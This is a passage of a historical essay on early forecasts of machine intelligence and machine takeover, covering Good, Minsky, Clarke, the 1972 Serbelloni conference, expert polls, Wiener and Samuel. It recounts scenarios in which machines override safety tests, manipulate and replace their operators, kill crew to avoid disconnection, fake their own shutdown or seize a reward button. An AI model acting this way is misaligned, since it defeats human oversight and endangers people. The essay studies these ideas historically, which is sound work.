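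The forecast has a weakness that his 1966 article avoids. A machine that starts out equal to an average person would be a poor designer, because an average person cannot improve a computer program at all. In Darrach's version, the machine surpasses people by studying, but neither more knowledge nor faster thinking would necessarily give it better ideas.

Elsewhere in the article, the researchers at Project MAC, where Minsky worked, made almost the same argument as Good, whom Darrach never mentions. They reasoned that people would first build a computer that could program a computer. Soon there would be another that could produce a machine far more intelligent and complex than itself, and its successors could do the same indefinitely. "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control," Minsky said.

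Darrach thought the first stage had begun. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum were using a computer to solve problems in chemistry, but having to reprogram it for each problem slowed them down. So Lederberg gave it some general rules for writing the programs itself. After some early success, he was convinced that computers could do the same in any field and would soon write programs that write programs. This process would become a spiral only if each program were better at writing programs than the one before.

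### Two reasons why people might not switch it off

Minsky told Darrach that the machines could not be relied on to act in people's interests unless people found a way to ensure it, which would be hard. People could program a computer to test every important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that overrode the test. It could do this without malice if it was ingenious enough to get round the restriction.

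Darrach asked why people could not simply unplug such a machine. Minsky answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind, and that America would be at their mercy if it switched off its computers.

Good answered the same question differently in his 1970 paper. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, the machine recommends its own operators and suggests paying them well. It picks older men, who are not worried about losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. It has its opponents mocked as "Ludditeniks", after the machine-breaking Luddites, and imprisoned or executed if necessary.

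Good's machine stays on because it outwits people, so his answer applies only to a very clever machine. In Minsky's answer, people leave the machine on because they cannot do without it, which could happen with quite a stupid machine and long before an intelligence explosion. One precaution against this, which Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert recommended, is to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything society needs to survive. Minsky told Darrach that he had warned the Pentagon, which paid for most AI research, "again and again", but that the people there did not seem to understand.

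Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, hoped that people and machines would work together without conflict. If they could not, he told Darrach, his loyalties were to intelligent life, "no matter in what medium it may arise". His view shows that Minsky raised a real question when he spoke of whether people would want to stay in control. Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it is of little use if the person it tells would rather let it go free.

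### Clarke's chain reaction

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke presented Good's and Minsky's views to a much larger public in *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in 1968. He quoted both at some length and accepted most of what they had said. He conceded that computers were nowhere near passing for human in conversation, and that two of them, in California and Moscow, were playing chess against each other badly as he wrote. He thought such failures gave people a false sense of security, and compared them to a buggy-whip manufacturer in 1900 who passes a broken-down car.

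Clarke expected "a kind of chain reaction" as soon as machines became intelligent, because they would rapidly improve themselves. He thought the merely intelligent machine would give way to the ultraintelligent one in a very few generations of computers, each lasting perhaps only a few months. If "very few" means five, and a generation takes three months, the change would take fifteen months. New computers would have to reach production far faster than any manufacturer managed in 1968.

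Clarke reverses Good's order of events. Good's explosion starts with the ultraintelligent machine, which he defined so that it was certain to be a better designer than its makers. Clarke puts that machine at the end of the explosion, so machines that are merely intelligent have to start it. His version is more realistic about how an ultraintelligent machine might arrive, but it doesn't guarantee that the first designer in the chain is good enough to design a better one. The chain could also die out, like the reaction in a uranium pile.

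Clarke quoted Good as saying, "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need make." But if merely intelligent machines design the ultraintelligent one, then people's own last invention was the machine that started the process.

The quotation matches neither of the two statements in the 1965 paper. It combines the subject of the earlier one with the ending of the later one, and it omits the condition that the machine be docile. Clarke gave no source, so Good may have put it this way somewhere else. Clarke also gave no source for the survival claim, which he softened to say that the survival of "our civilization" may depend on such machines, because they could answer all our questions and solve all our problems. That reason is clearer than any Good gave in his paper.

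Clarke also quoted a remark in which Good does admit danger: "If we build an ultraintelligent machine, we will be playing with fire." Good added that people had played with fire before and that "it helped keep the other animals at bay". Clarke replied that when the machine arrives, we may be the other animals, and "look what's happened to them". His objection is fair, because fire has no plans of its own and people learned to manage it by using their greater intelligence.

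### "Need", and what people would do all day

Clarke wrote of Good's last-invention claim, "*Need* is the operative word here." He estimated that perhaps 99% of all the people who ever lived had known only need and never had the luxury of choice. He thought the ultraintelligent machine would end that, and that its greatest service might be to force people to think about what human life is for. Good had claimed only that people would no longer need to invent. Clarke extended this to nearly every kind of necessity, a much larger claim that depends even more on the machine's goodwill.

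Clarke expected even superior people to become unemployable well before the late twenty-first century. Gardeners, handymen, builders and fishermen would keep their jobs longest, because no two of their tasks are the same, though he thought specially bred apes might take those jobs too. Society would have to plan for "full unemployment". Boredom would replace war and hunger as the great enemy, and he saw education as the remedy. Within fifty years everybody would have to reach the level of the average college graduate, which he called semiliterate, to have "a sporting chance of seeing the year 2200".

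He also asked how many people an automated world would require. He considered zero a possible answer, and not a trivial one, but guessed about a million. If the machines agreed, he wrote, they might order euthanasia for everybody with an IQ below 150, though he hoped such drastic measures would not be necessary. This is a strange joke for an essay that goes on to predict peace, but its arithmetic is sound. On the usual scale, about 1.3 million of the world's three billion people would have scored above 150.

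Clarke preferred a future in which people are few and mostly nomadic, and the land has largely gone back to wilderness. The machines have their own culture in the deep sea or in orbit. The two societies deal with each other "continuously but lightly", with no areas of conflict. Clarke saw no reason this arrangement could not remain stable for many centuries. He compared it to that of the Amish of Pennsylvania, who reject much of modern technology and prosper within a society that uses it.

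The comparison with the Amish is weaker than it looks, because the Amish have legal rights and human neighbours who mostly see nothing wrong with leaving them alone. Clarke did not say what would similarly protect people from the machines. Animals are the closer case, as he had just pointed out, and they do badly wherever people want their land, even when nobody bears them ill will. His two societies could live in peace only if the machines wanted nothing people have, or cared about people. Since he had dropped the proviso that the machines be docile, he had no reason to expect either.

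He may not have been certain of it. He thought the machines might eventually leave for the stars. He took the other possibility from a short story by Fredric Brown, in which someone asks a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer makes sure that people no longer control its power supply, and then answers, "Now there is."

### Kubrick's film

Clarke published the essay the year *2001: A Space Odyssey* reached cinemas. He had written the film with its director, Stanley Kubrick, who consulted Good about supercomputers. Good had written about ultraintelligent machines and, like Kubrick, was a keen chess player. It is unclear how much of the film came from Good. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences elected him a member in 1995.

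The film's computer, HAL 9000, runs a spaceship, talks fluently and beats an astronaut at chess. When the crew plan to disconnect it, it kills all but one of them, and the survivor barely manages to shut it down by hand. HAL does not design a better computer, so the film has no intelligence explosion. The film is instead about docility, the part of Good's argument that Clarke left out of his essay, and about the difficulty of switching off a machine that is not docile.

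Clarke does not seem to have been preoccupied with real robots at the time. Kuipers and colleagues recall that he visited Shakey just after the film came out and was more interested in discussing the film's review in the *New York Times*.

### Lukasiewicz and a novel of 1977

Julius Lukasiewicz's *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974) repeats Good's survival claim, softened by a "may". The same sentence raises the possibility that the machine takes over and makes people redundant, a word Good also used. Lukasiewicz added that the machine might instead "develop another form of life". Good had put the hope on the first page of his paper and the fear a few pages later. Side by side, they are easier to recognize as two forecasts about the same machine, with nothing to show which is likelier.

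In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Lukasiewicz thought it unlikely that "a merely intelligent man" could predict the effects of an ultraintelligent device, though he found the temptation to speculate irresistible. If he was right, Good had no basis for valuing the machine at a megakeynes or any other figure.

He was only partly right. A beginner playing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, since that would take a grandmaster's skill. But the beginner can predict the result with great confidence, because the grandmaster is obviously trying to win. In the same way, people could foresee a good deal about an ultraintelligent machine if they knew its aims, but very little if they didn't, however well they understood its abilities. Its aims are therefore the most important thing to know, and Good had said in 1970 that the machine's motivation was the thing to watch.

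Thomas J. Ryan based a novel on that ignorance. In lukeprog's summary of *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program learns to break into computers and spreads from one to the next. It then finds new ways to improve its own intelligence, much as Minsky had imagined, and works to protect itself and acquire more resources. Eventually it fakes its own death, so that people believe they have shut it down while it grows in secret before turning on them. Good and Minsky had both explained why people might fail to switch off such a machine.

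## What AI researchers said in 1972 and 1973 about machines taking over

In June 1972, ten men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, discussing what might happen to people if machines matched them in intelligence. Donald Michie, a close friend of Good's from Bletchley Park who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, organised the conference. He put Good's 1965 paper on the reading list, so some of the best-known AI researchers had its argument to hand when they discussed a take-over by machines.

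Historians paid the conference almost no attention until Powell reconstructed it from Michie's papers and those of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded it.

### Who went and what they read

Nine of the ten worked in computing. Cordell Green came from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London and Alan Robinson from Syracuse University. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. The others were Michie himself and John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but he had left to found Stanford's AI project in 1963 and was still at Stanford.)

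The tenth man was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came. Michie insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives, and Green's outline leaves her out. Olson thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

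The reading list was just as narrow. Apart from Good's paper, it included two technical papers on reasoning programs that do not mention society, and a new article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a critic from within the field. For the theme of the conference, Michie relied on a 1971 paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, "Social implications of intelligent machines". Gregory had helped found the Edinburgh department but had since moved to Bristol, and he did not attend.

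Gregory argued that important social effects can have causes that nobody notices. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which led to poor housing in hard-to-drain valleys, where people fell ill. Anyone asked beforehand to name the dangers of a bus would probably have thought of runaway horses. If Gregory was right, even careful experts on machine intelligence will miss some of its worst effects. Good's argument has the same weakness, since he followed up only one consequence of building the machine.

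Gregory also pointed out that nobody had an agreed definition of intelligence, and that the effects of intelligent machines would depend greatly on what kind of intelligence they had. He proposed avoiding the worst effects by making machine intelligence substantially different from human intelligence. This probably would not help with an ultraintelligent machine. A machine could think very differently from people and still far surpass everyone, and people would then find it harder to predict. The difference would make the machine safer only if it left the machine unable to do some things people can do, and such a machine would not meet Good's definition.

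### The dangers they listed

Green's outline lists the dangers the group discussed:

- People lose their freedom because machines make decisions for them.
- People lose control of systems that have become too complex to understand.
- Automatic networks that run cities disregard human values.
- Political megalomaniacs use the machines.
- Democracies become tyrannical, with better ways to watch, persuade and coerce people.
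- Countries engage in "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

None of these requires a machine cleverer than people, let alone an intelligence explosion. Michie (1973) explained how the loss of control might happen in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature* that February. Cities would link up the computers that ran their telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks and hospitals. Ordinary computing would bring most of this about anyway, but the networks would probably also acquire some ability to plan and decide for themselves. Residents could then come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled.

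Minsky had described this kind of dependence to Darrach. The megalomaniac, by contrast, needs a machine that does what he tells it, so docility makes this danger worse. The last item on the list, international competition, is the one that worried Good by 1998.

The group also suggested that governments could monitor and restrict access to large databases to hinder megalomaniacs. To guard against the loss of control, it recommended research on "program-understanding programs", which would explain other programs to people. This is close to Good's idea that the machine should tell people how to control it, but it is easier to trust because the explaining program need not be the one people are worried about. The explaining program would still have to be simple enough for people to check.

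Green listed one possibility as "controversial" rather than good or bad, namely that people would merge with intelligent computer systems into "mixed societies". Good had considered only whether people would keep or lose control of the machines.

At the end, the group signed a joint conclusion. They agreed that people could now see a wide range of increasingly important social consequences following from computer science and automation, but that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree". The conclusion did not commit anybody to further work on the consequences, but Michie's article in *Nature* describes the meeting as an early stage of a study that he expected to take a number of years.

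### McCarthy's reasons for waiting

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose 2016 book is the only earlier history to mention the conference, wrote that McCarthy refused to go because he thought it was too soon to speculate. Powell corrects this, since the Rockefeller Foundation's records show that McCarthy attended as an expert speaker. She also quotes him as saying it was "too early to speculate", but she takes the quotation from the same page of Boden's book, so these may not be his exact words.

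Still, the words are close to what McCarthy thought. He planned to tell the conference that decisions about how to use human-level AI could wait, because by the time people understood it well enough to build it, they would know much more about what each policy would lead to. He also suspected that the participants might waste one another's time.

McCarthy thought people could probably write programs more intelligent than themselves in every way. He also expected that a machine equal to a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers, presumably because the same program would run on better hardware. This is Good's conclusion, or close to it, but it does not require the machine to design anything, because people would build the faster computer as they had built all the earlier ones.

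McCarthy was less worried than Good about whether machines would be docile. He thought a machine would not want freedom or power unless programmers made the effort to imitate the complexity of human motives, and that it would be easier and better to write a program that told people how to achieve their goals within limits they had set. He made an exception for systems that improve themselves in ways nobody understands. If a machine learned by getting its designer to press a reward button, it might find that controlling the designer was easier than pleasing him. Good had proposed this kind of training in 1965. McCarthy considered the existing attempts at self-improving systems too primitive to be dangerous.

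According to Powell, McCarthy expected that with AI "we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". He thought one of the first things to ask an intelligent system was how people should use it. This has the same problem as Good's proviso, which is that people may not be able to trust the machine's advice. McCarthy could reply that his machine would have no motive to deceive anybody. But then the safety of waiting depends on whether he was right about motives, which people could have begun to study in 1972.

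### Michie's questionnaire

Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, to see whether the discussion had changed their minds. He asked them to say, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would approximate adult human intelligence and when the research would have significant industrial uses. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, be unaffected or improve, and whether there was a significant risk of "an ultimate 'take-over'". Powell does not report the ten men's answers.

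Michie did publish the results of a larger poll, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He wrote only that it took place in 1972. *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Powell thinks it was the Serbelloni questionnaire again, and she is very probably right, because the questions match so closely.

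*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, lists how many people chose each date for AI at the level of an adult human. The numbers add up to 63, so four of the 67 presumably did not answer.

| Time until adult-level AI | Number of experts | Share of the 63 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% | 1977 |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% | 1982 |
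| 20 years | 16 | 25% | 1992 |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% | After 2022 |

These answers are much more cautious than the forecasts usually quoted from the period, such as the three to eight years that Darrach attributed to Minsky in 1970 (Minsky denied saying it). Only about a quarter of the experts in the poll expected an adult-level machine within twenty years. Good was also more optimistic than most of them. According to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), by 1970 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine, not just an adult-level one, in about 1994, give or take ten years.

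AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* observes that the experts of 1972 do not seem especially optimistic, even compared with later ones, and that almost three-quarters of their predictions could still prove right when it was written. The fifty-year date has since passed, in 2022, without a machine that could match an adult at everything, so 37 of the 63 predictions have turned out to be too optimistic and 26 may still be right.

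Michie gave no exact figures for the take-over question, but he reported that about half of those who replied thought the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most of the experts also thought that success in machine intelligence would improve human intellectual and cultural life, so at least some probably expected this benefit while seeing a serious risk of take-over, as Good did.

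### What 67 experts can show

The poll is good evidence that Good was not alone in worrying about a take-over by machines. Around half of those who answered would not call the risk negligible, even though almost none of them expected human-level machines within ten years.

The survey is poor evidence of the exact proportion. Michie did not explain how the 67 experts were chosen or how many others declined to take part. People who found the subject silly may not have bothered to respond. Even if the experts were a random sample of the field and 60 of them answered the question, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 40% or 60%.

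The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. One person may call a 5% risk of losing control of human affairs "substantial", while another may reserve the word for 40%. Some may have been thinking of a machine that seizes power, and others of people who gradually hand it over. It is also unclear whether they were judging the risk if human-level machines are built or the overall risk, which includes the chance that they never are. Someone who was sure that such a machine would take over, but saw only a 10% chance that anyone would ever build one, would put the first risk at about 100% and the second at about 10%.

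The poll also cannot show how likely a take-over was. Being good at writing programs that play chess or prove theorems does not obviously make someone good at predicting what a much cleverer machine would do, and none of the 67 respondents had ever seen one. Their reasons would be more useful than their answers, but Michie did not publish any, so we cannot tell from the poll whether those who called the risk substantial accepted Good's argument or had even heard of it.

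### Products instead of a take-over

Others who studied the future of AI at the time hardly considered a takeover. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues began *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973) by saying that machines were "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought. They listed products that might come out of the research and asked experts when each would appear and what it would do to society.

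They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the group's overall answers, and can then revise their own. The same four researchers described the study in "Intelligent machines are on the way", an article in IEEE Spectrum (1974). The study took three rounds and about five hours of each expert's time, and 41 experts gave their opinions on 21 products. The table shows when the experts expected prototypes of some of these products.

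| Product | What it would do | Prototype expected |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Recognise people by voice, fingerprints or face | Late 1970s |
| Universal game player | Learn a new game as a person does, and play at any level up to master | By 1980 |
| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble products by sight and touch | About 1980 |
| Robot tutor | Teach nearly as well as a human teacher | Early 1980s |
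| Automated intelligence system | Watch incoming information, connect facts and draw conclusions | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Type ordinary speech as accurately as a human typist | Mid-1980s |

These dates are hard to reconcile with Michie's poll. A machine would need a good part of an adult's intelligence to teach nearly as well as a person, or to learn any game from an explanation, yet only one of Michie's 63 experts expected adult-level AI by 1982. People who forecast one product at a time may overlook how much general understanding it needs. The four researchers partly recognized this. They pointed out that a computer cannot even divide speech into words without knowledge of the language's structure and often of the meaning, and that nobody yet knew how to supply enough of that knowledge.

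The researchers also had trouble with the method. Some of the experts disliked it and answered half-heartedly. True experts tended to rate their expertise modestly while novices inflated theirs, so nearly everyone was rated moderately expert and the best-informed answers lost their extra weight. The researchers also knew that people tend to overestimate how much will happen soon and underestimate how much will happen later.

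The article uses "machine takeover" to mean machines taking over human tasks, although a line under its headline warns that automatic thinkers may "control" our future. The researchers expected this to put people out of work, concentrate decisions in fewer hands and make people completely dependent on machines for things like economic forecasts. Governments might use the systems to monitor citizens. The most immediate danger was physical, since some mobile robots were already fast and powerful enough to injure anyone in their way.

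They proposed a review board, like those that deal with safety and ethics in medicine, which could set standards, suggest safety guidelines and recommend new laws. AI researchers would sit on it, along with legal and political advisers where necessary. This plan is more definite than anything in the Serbelloni group's conclusion, perhaps because a robot that might run over a child is a more definite problem than a take-over. The board also resembles the association that Good had called for in 1970, although Good wanted his to study the ultraintelligent machine.

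Interest in the subject was growing. The main international AI conference of 1973 devoted three sessions to the field's funding, applications and impact. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), published in a newsletter for AI researchers, called this a "timely burst of attention".

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill was finishing a report on British AI research for the Science Research Council. It came out in 1973 as *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*. Lighthill wanted the council's money to go to industrial and biomedical applications rather than building robots, and he was especially critical of Michie's work. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on the report in deciding to end support for AI research in all but two universities.

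Michie knew that Lighthill's review could harm his field. He tried to put Lighthill in touch with American researchers, and in February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Powell thinks this led Michie to change the conference he was planning. In April 1971 he had meant to call it "The social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher" and to discuss only threats: unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's idea of their own intellect. By June 1972 the title referred to the "social implications" of the research rather than the researcher's responsibility, and the group was to consider good applications as well as bad ones.

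Green's outline lists benefits as well as dangers. The benefits include a richer mental life for ordinary citizens, computer aids for artists and composers, and an "overwhelming" contribution to science. Michie's article adds that intelligent factories could restore the variety of hand-made goods, and that hobbyists might build their own houses.

Someone whose laboratory is about to lose its funding has an obvious reason to talk about benefits, and the timing fits. But the evidence is only circumstantial, as Powell's cautious wording allows. Any fair discussion of a new technology would include its benefits, and Michie may have realised this as he planned the conference. Despite the threat to funding, the group also recorded the risks of tyranny and loss of control, which people meeting only to defend their work would have left out.

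### Was "too early" an honest reason?

Powell's main charge is that it was disingenuous to say 1972 was too early. The group spent five days speculating, listed specific dangers and filled in forecasts, and then put off doing anything. She thinks Michie was protecting his funding, and that McCarthy relied on his own confident speculation that AI would help solve the problems it caused.

A simpler explanation is that the programs of 1972 were weak. Michie's article describes some of the best. A robot at the Stanford Research Institute could plan how to push boxes from room to room. Another, at Stanford University, could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, working by touch. A program called DENDRAL identified certain kinds of organic compound better than postdoctoral chemists did, but only because its designers had given it a lot of chemical knowledge.

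Michie also explained that even very simple problems could defeat the existing methods. In one toy problem, the world has only two places, "here" and "there", and a blind robot has to carry something red from one to the other. If the robot plans by formal logic, somebody must tell it what each action changes and also everything the action leaves unchanged. The number of these statements made automatic reasoning unmanageable even in this tiny world. Michie thought that going to the tobacconist and back was much harder for a machine than going to the moon, because equations describe a spacecraft's flight, but on the way to the shop the stairs may be blocked or the front door locked.

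A researcher who worked on such problems every day could sincerely feel that a take-over was too remote to plan for. Lord Balfour, a banker with no research grant to protect, was also unsure that the time was right. The joint conclusion is also odd as self-defence. Researchers anxious to impress their funders would hardly say that their subject had yet to develop "to any significant degree", though saying so could serve as a request for more time and money.

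But the weakness of existing programs justified delay for only some of the dangers. A government could watch its citizens, or a city link up its computers, without a machine that could find its way to the tobacconist. Michie himself wrote that most of the linking would happen through conventional technology. The group had little excuse for putting off those problems until machine intelligence was more advanced, and here Powell's charge is convincing, at least as a criticism of their reasoning. It is harder to tell whether they were insincere, because people can sincerely believe bad arguments.

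The case for waiting is stronger with a machine take-over, because rules written in 1972 for an ultraintelligent machine might have been useless for the machines people eventually built. But the case still depends on how long preparation takes. If safeguards need fifteen years of work and the machine is twenty years away, people can wait five years but not ten. About a quarter of Michie's experts thought human-level machines would arrive within twenty years, and McCarthy thought it might take five years or five hundred. Someone who believes it could take five has no good reason to put off the discussion.

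Michie did not want to put it off, so in 1973 he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for the idea among the others. He then tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and again in 1976, this time inviting a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, among others. He could not find the money or enough people willing to come.

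## The objections and silence of other AI pioneers

No leading AI researcher of the 1960s or 1970s seems to have published a reply to Good's argument, but some people rejected ideas it depends on. Hubert Dreyfus denied that a digital computer could match human intelligence, and Arthur Samuel denied that a machine could have a will of its own. Joseph Weizenbaum objected to giving human problems to machines at all. Many others wrote about AI without mentioning machines cleverer than people.

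### Dreyfus on digital computers

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who were so successful at distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The chess program he then wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

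Dreyfus thought failures like this had a common cause, which he illustrated with betting on a horse. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the horse may also be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. People keep countless possibilities like these at the edge of their attention without checking each one. Dreyfus argued that a digital computer must either check them all and never finish, or leave some out and sometimes bet badly. He thought computers also lacked the human abilities to tell what is essential from what is not and to tolerate ambiguity.

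Dreyfus applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Simon's group wanted its General Problem Solver, a program that solved logic problems and puzzles, to work on improving its own operation. Dreyfus objected that a program can't plan improvements unless it can identify which operations matter. If it needs a second program to identify them, the second needs a third, and so on until a programmer supplies the answer. If he was right, digital computers could never carry on Good's chain of machines designing better machines without people.

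People also have to judge what matters, and nobody programs them. Dreyfus answered that people start with a vague sense that something is wrong and discover what they need by finding what relieves that feeling. But a program that can recognise an improvement, as Minsky required in 1966, doesn't need an endless series of other programs to determine what matters.

Dreyfus did not deny that people could build an intelligent machine of some other kind. He thought significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing prototype was the human brain. The preface to Dreyfus (1972), *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why people could not construct an artificial agent with a body, if they used components sufficiently like a human being's. Good wanted to build a network modelled on the brain and give it limbs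 and senses, so Dreyfus's objection hardly applies to Good's machine, apart from the conventional computer attached to it.

Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do. One beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and today's AI systems, which run on digital computers, handle ambiguous language well. He was closer to the truth about the methods of his time, since today's systems are networks that learn from examples instead of using rules written by hand.

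Dreyfus's 1965 paper lists 43 works in its bibliography, none by Good. This is unsurprising, because he based the paper on a talk he gave in August 1964, before Good's paper came out.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Good's proviso that the machine be docile implies that it might not be. Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel had already disagreed about that possibility in 1960. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel worked at IBM, where he had written a checkers program that learned from experience.

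Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used Samuel's program as evidence that machines can surpass their makers. After ten to twenty hours of playing and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines no longer have completely effective control over them. He took seriously the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate people.

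Wiener was especially worried about speed. He conceded that people might always be able to understand eventually what a machine was doing, but they might understand too late to turn it off. If a machine makes a thousand decisions a second and its operator needs ten minutes to see that something is wrong, the machine will have made 600,000 decisions by then.

He also expected machines to follow instructions too literally. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to train on war games, since there are not enough real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and still destroy the country.

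Wiener compared the intelligent machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but, he wrote, "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought many Romans must have ended up doing what their clever Greek slaves wanted.

Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* also quotes him as saying that, despite what Wiener thought, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline saying that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over the world. A year earlier, IBM had printed the lecture in which Good said that an explosion of machine intelligence might end in the extermination of the human race.

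Samuel was right that a machine's output depends on what people put in, but people may not know what output their instructions will produce. A programmer can write a short program to find the smallest prime number above a billion. The program determines the answer, but most programmers will not know that it is 1,000,000,007 until the machine prints it. Similarly, Samuel gave his checkers program everything it needed to beat him without knowing which moves it would make.

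Samuel's point that machines have no will is a better answer to the comparison with slaves. A Greek philosopher had interests of his own before he was enslaved, whereas a machine gets its aims from its makers or its training, so it need not become rebellious as it becomes more intelligent. If Samuel was right, Good's proviso would be easy to satisfy, but a machine without a will can still do harm, as the bottle factory does when it ruins its owner. Wiener mentioned genies because they take wishes literally, which a machine can also do.

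Wiener had once held much the same view as Samuel. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines were "not those of an independent will" but came from human stupidity. Samuel called that paper level-headed, but he thought that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. In 1981, however, machines were still far too weak to test Wiener's claims about highly intelligent ones. Samuel himself noted that Wiener had been wrong in 1952 to think that some difficult tasks were impossible for computers.

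Wiener died in 1964, so he never saw Good's paper in print. He came close to one part of Good's argument in his last book on the subject, *God and Golem, Inc*, where he argued that machines can learn and can make other machines "in their own image". But Good's explosion requires machines that make better machines, not just copies of themselves. In 1960 Wiener also thought that for a long time there would always be some level of thinking at which the brain was better. He feared that machines would dominate people well before they met anything like Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

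The historian Sungook Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes widespread fear of technology that had escaped human control. But some of the best-known critics, such as Lewis Mumford, were more afraid of obedient machines. Mumford wrote in 1964 that automation had removed the most serious weakness of authoritarian systems, their dependence on people who sometimes disobeyed.

### Weizenbaum and human judgement

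Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, objected to Samuel and Good's shared assumption that people should use intelligent machines to solve their problems if the machines are able and willing. Michie put Weizenbaum's 1972 article "On the impact of the computer on society" on the same reading list as Good's paper. According to Powell, Weizenbaum complained in the article that "the typical essay" on computers relied on computer scientists to protect everybody from harm. He wanted people to consider side effects, such as what computers would do to "man's image of himself", and to look for human answers to human questions.

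In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum condemned AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to question their effect on humanity. Many of the men who had gone to Villa Serbelloni became his outspoken critics.

Richard Gregory, whose paper had set the theme for that conference, raised a similar difficulty about a machine judge. He argued that measuring its results could not settle whether to have one, because that was a moral question.

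This kind of objection still applies if the machine is ultraintelligent and perfectly docile, but acting on it can harm people. Suppose that human judges convict 20 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and a machine would convict only one. Keeping the human judges sends 19 more of them to prison. Someone who thinks that only a person has the right to judge another may accept those extra wrongful convictions, though the people convicted probably would not.

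This objection doesn't refute Good's claim that people would need to invent nothing more, because deciding who should go to prison is not an invention. It is a stronger objection to his wider hopes. He thought machines might solve the problems that people create, and in 1982 he was willing to consider asking one to solve the problems of ethics. He also relied on the machine itself for protection, a stranger choice than the computer scientist, because he wanted it to tell people how to control it.

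### Did the pioneers overlook machines beyond human level?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) quotes Good's paragraph in full, including the proviso about docility. He then complains that the pioneers of AI believed human-level machines were imminent but mostly "did not contemplate the possibility of greater-than-human AI". He adds that they mostly did not accept that their work might involve any risk, and that they gave "no lip service" to safety or to the ethics of creating artificial minds.

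Simon's predictions fit the complaint about ability. In 1957 he expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had, but he did not say what would happen after that. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, which would mean surpassing every person at chess. His other predictions for the decade were more modest: an important new theorem, music of some aesthetic value, and psychological theories in the form of computer programs.

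Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman's 1963 anthology provides even better evidence for Bostrom. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, they described intelligence as a continuum, with existing programs near the bottom and human intelligence as a milestone further up. They saw no reason to suppose that machines would never reach human intelligence, because nobody had shown an insurmountable obstacle anywhere along the continuum. The same reasoning suggests that machines could surpass it, but they did not draw that conclusion in this passage.

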